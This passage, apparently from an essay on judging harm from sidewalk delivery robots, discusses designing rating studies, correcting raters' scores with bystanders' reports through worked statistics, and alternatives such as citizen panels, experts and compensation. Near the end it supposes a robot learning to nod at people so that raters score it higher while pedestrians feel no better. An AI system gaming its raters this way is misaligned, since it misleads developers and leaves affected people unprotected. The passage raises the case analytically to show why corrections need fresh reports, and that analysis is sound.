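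A rater should also be able to reject both films. Johnston and colleagues advise against ranking formats because a ranking doesn't necessarily show whether people would pay for any of the options. They prefer a single choice between the present situation and one change. The rater could compare each film of a robot passing with an ordinary walk on a pavement without robots, and say whether the difference is acceptable.

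The wording of the question matters as much as the answer options. Coyne points out that a developer who asks "Which best fits company policy?" wants raters to extend the company's judgment, while one who asks whether most people would find something offensive wants evidence about the community. Neither question is about the person in the film. A developer who wants a proxy judgment could ask, "How comfortable was the person in the grey coat?" and then ask for reasons, which would show whether raters had answered that question. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

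A rating study has no direct counterpart to a reminder of the household budget, because raters spend nothing. If a developer imitated a budget by giving each rater 100 points of harm to divide among ten films, a rater who found all ten passes terrifying and a rater who found them all harmless would both give each film 10 points. Telling raters how much a wider pass delays the customer is useful if they are judging which behaviour is best overall, but the delay is irrelevant if they are judging how the pedestrian felt.

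"Conservative" has to mean something different in a rating study than in an oil spill case, where a low value protects the defendant from an inflated claim. A low estimate of harm in a rating study would protect the company whose robot caused it, and any mistake would hurt the pedestrian. The instruction in *SocialPersona* is sensible for its purpose, but a rater who applied it to a robot would report no injury whenever the wheel was out of view.

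A developer that favours bystanders would treat an unclear film as possibly harmful. Taken too far, this would produce robots that stop for everyone, which would disadvantage customers, some of whom may order deliveries because they can't walk to a shop. Johnston and colleagues suggest a way to limit the problem. Researchers who can't settle an assumption should calculate the total under several assumptions and publish all the results. A city could then see how much of the estimated harm depends on the cautious choice.

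Under the new standard for judging surveys, a developer testing its own ratings could run ten checks, publish only the seven that went well and say that the weight of the evidence was in its favour. It could guard against suspicion of selective reporting by publishing its tests and its criteria for failure before collecting any ratings. Some economists recommend this for surveys too, so that readers can tell planned results from those researchers found by searching the data.

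### Correcting raters' scores with bystanders' reports

A developer can calibrate raters' scores without asking every bystander. It can ask bystanders to score a random sample of encounters, measure how far the raters' scores differ from theirs, and use that difference to correct the remaining scores.

Suppose that raters watch 1,000 clips and score how comfortable the person in each one was, from 0 to 100. Their mean score is 70. The developer draws 100 of the clips at random and obtains scores from the people in them. For these 100 clips, the raters' mean is 71 and the bystanders' mean is 60, so the raters are 11 points too high. The corrected mean for all 1,000 clips is

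$$70 + (60 - 71) = 59$$

The bystanders' mean of 60 is probably slightly too high for the full set, because the raters scored the 100 clips as slightly more comfortable than the full set (71 against 70). The correction adjusts for this difference.

The uncertainty comes from the variation in the raters' errors. If the differences between the two scores for the same clip have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the mean difference is 20/√100 = 2. The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus about twice that, or 55 to 63, ignoring sampling error in the larger set. A developer that wants to err in the bystander's favour would plan for 55. A few people can have scores near zero even when the average is much higher, so a developer that wants to guarantee a minimum level of welfare also needs the individual reports.

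Calibration also shows whether the raters' scores make the estimate more precise. Suppose bystanders' scores and raters' scores each have a standard deviation of 20. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 20, so the developer would get an equally wide interval from the 100 bystanders' scores alone. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the differences falls to about 12.6 and the interval narrows to about 2.5 points either side. Reaching that precision with bystanders alone would take 250 of them. If the correlation is below 0.5, this simple correction is less precise than using the bystanders alone.

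The calibrated study can save a lot of money when raters do well. If, for illustration, a rating costs $1 and finding and interviewing a bystander costs $30, the calibrated study costs $4,000, while interviewing the bystanders in all 1,000 clips would cost $30,000.

Correcting the mean doesn't correct the ranking, however. Subtracting 11 points from every clip leaves the clips in the same order, so a robot trained on the corrected scores would behave as before. The developer has to look for errors that differ between kinds of behaviour. Suppose that half of the 100 clips show close passes and half show wide ones:

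| | Raters' mean | Bystanders' mean | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close passes | 72 | 48 | −24 |
| Wide passes | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| All 100 clips | 71 | 60 | −11 |

The raters slightly prefer close passes. The overall correction preserves that preference, but separate corrections reverse it. Each separate correction uses only 50 reports, and dividing the clips further, by time of day or by whether the pedestrian uses a cane, would soon leave too few reports in each group.

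### When the correction fails

The interval from 55 to 63 covers only chance variation in which clips the developer drew, not a change of setting. Most people hear a robot coming on a quiet street, but they may not at a railway station, so the 11-point correction from the street could be far too small there. The developer would need new reports from the station before applying any correction to it.

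The bystanders who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the developer had to draw 160 clips to get 100 replies, and the 60 people who didn't reply would have given an average score of 44. If raters gave both groups' clips an average score of 71, the mean for all 160 bystanders is 54 and the corrected mean is 53, which lies outside the interval. Approaching more people in the same way would make the interval narrower without moving it towards 53.

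The developer has films of the people who refused to answer, which an ordinary survey would not have. If raters score those encounters much lower than the others, the refusals are probably not random, and the developer can give more weight to similar encounters among the people who answered. This doesn't help if the difference is invisible on film, as it would be for a person who left quickly because the robot had scared them.

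A correction describes how raters misjudge the robot's present behaviour, but training the robot to please raters will change that behaviour. Suppose the robot learns to nod at people, and the raters' mean rises from 70 to 80 while pedestrians feel no better. The old correction gives 69, although the true figure is still 59. The developer therefore has to collect new reports after each round of training, ideally from encounters not used in training.

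Johnston and colleagues are wary of a different kind of adjustment, in which researchers change or discard answers based on respondents' replies to follow-up questions, such as how sure they are. They see no objective standard for doing this, and warn that the remaining respondents may no longer represent the population. Bystanders' reports are a better standard than raters' confidence. But bystanders may exaggerate, may have grown used to the robots or may not know what happened, and calibrating ratings to their reports carries these errors into the rating of every clip.

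### Replacing or supplementing remote raters

Recruiting affected people as raters requires the smallest change to how developers work. Regular pedestrians, including wheelchair users and people with poor sight, could rate the same films for similar pay, though finding them would cost more. They would recognise a blocked kerb that another rater might miss. But they would still be watching a film of somebody else, and those who want the robots gone would have a reason to exaggerate. Lambert also raises the question of how repetitive rating shifts people's preferences. A pedestrian who watches a thousand close passes a week may stop reacting to them. The developer could replace its raters regularly, but it would have to train the new ones.

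Unlike people who rate clips separately, a panel of affected people can hear evidence, question the company and set a rule. With invented figures, paying 50 people $200 a day for four days would cost $40,000 before staff and travel. That is a lot to spend on scoring clips, but not on deciding how close robots may pass across a whole city. Critics of focus groups object that members influence each other, so 50 people who have talked for four days don't supply 50 independent reports. People who work shifts or care for children may be unable to attend. A company can ignore the panel's advice unless it has agreed beforehand to follow it.

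Experts are most useful for measurable effects. An audiologist can determine how loud a robot must be for a person with partial hearing to notice it in traffic, and an accessibility specialist can say how much room a wheelchair needs. Sensors can then check whether every encounter meets these requirements at almost no extra cost. But an expert who decides how much fright is acceptable is again making a proxy judgment, and physicians predicted patients' wishes no better than relatives did. A developer that chooses and pays its own experts can also keep looking until it finds some who agree with it.

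The company could instead compensate people after harm occurs. This would give it a reason to avoid harm without anyone having to predict how pedestrians feel, and a court could examine each injury in detail. Compensation works best for injuries like a broken ankle, where the victim knows what happened and has medical bills to prove it. It works poorly when few victims claim. Suppose a company causes 1,000 losses of $400 each a year, and only one in ten leads to a successful claim. The company pays $40,000 for $400,000 of harm, so it would save money by not spending $100,000 on a measure that would prevent all of it.

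A court could multiply each award by ten to make up for claims that were never filed, but it would have to know how many there were, and awards of $4,000 for a $400 loss would encourage false claims. Money also comes too late for an injury that nobody would accept at any price. People who merely step aside have no individual claim worth making. A city could charge the operator a fee for each trip and spend the money on wider pavements, but to set the fee it would have to estimate how much stepping aside inconveniences people, either by asking them or by finding someone to judge on their behalf.
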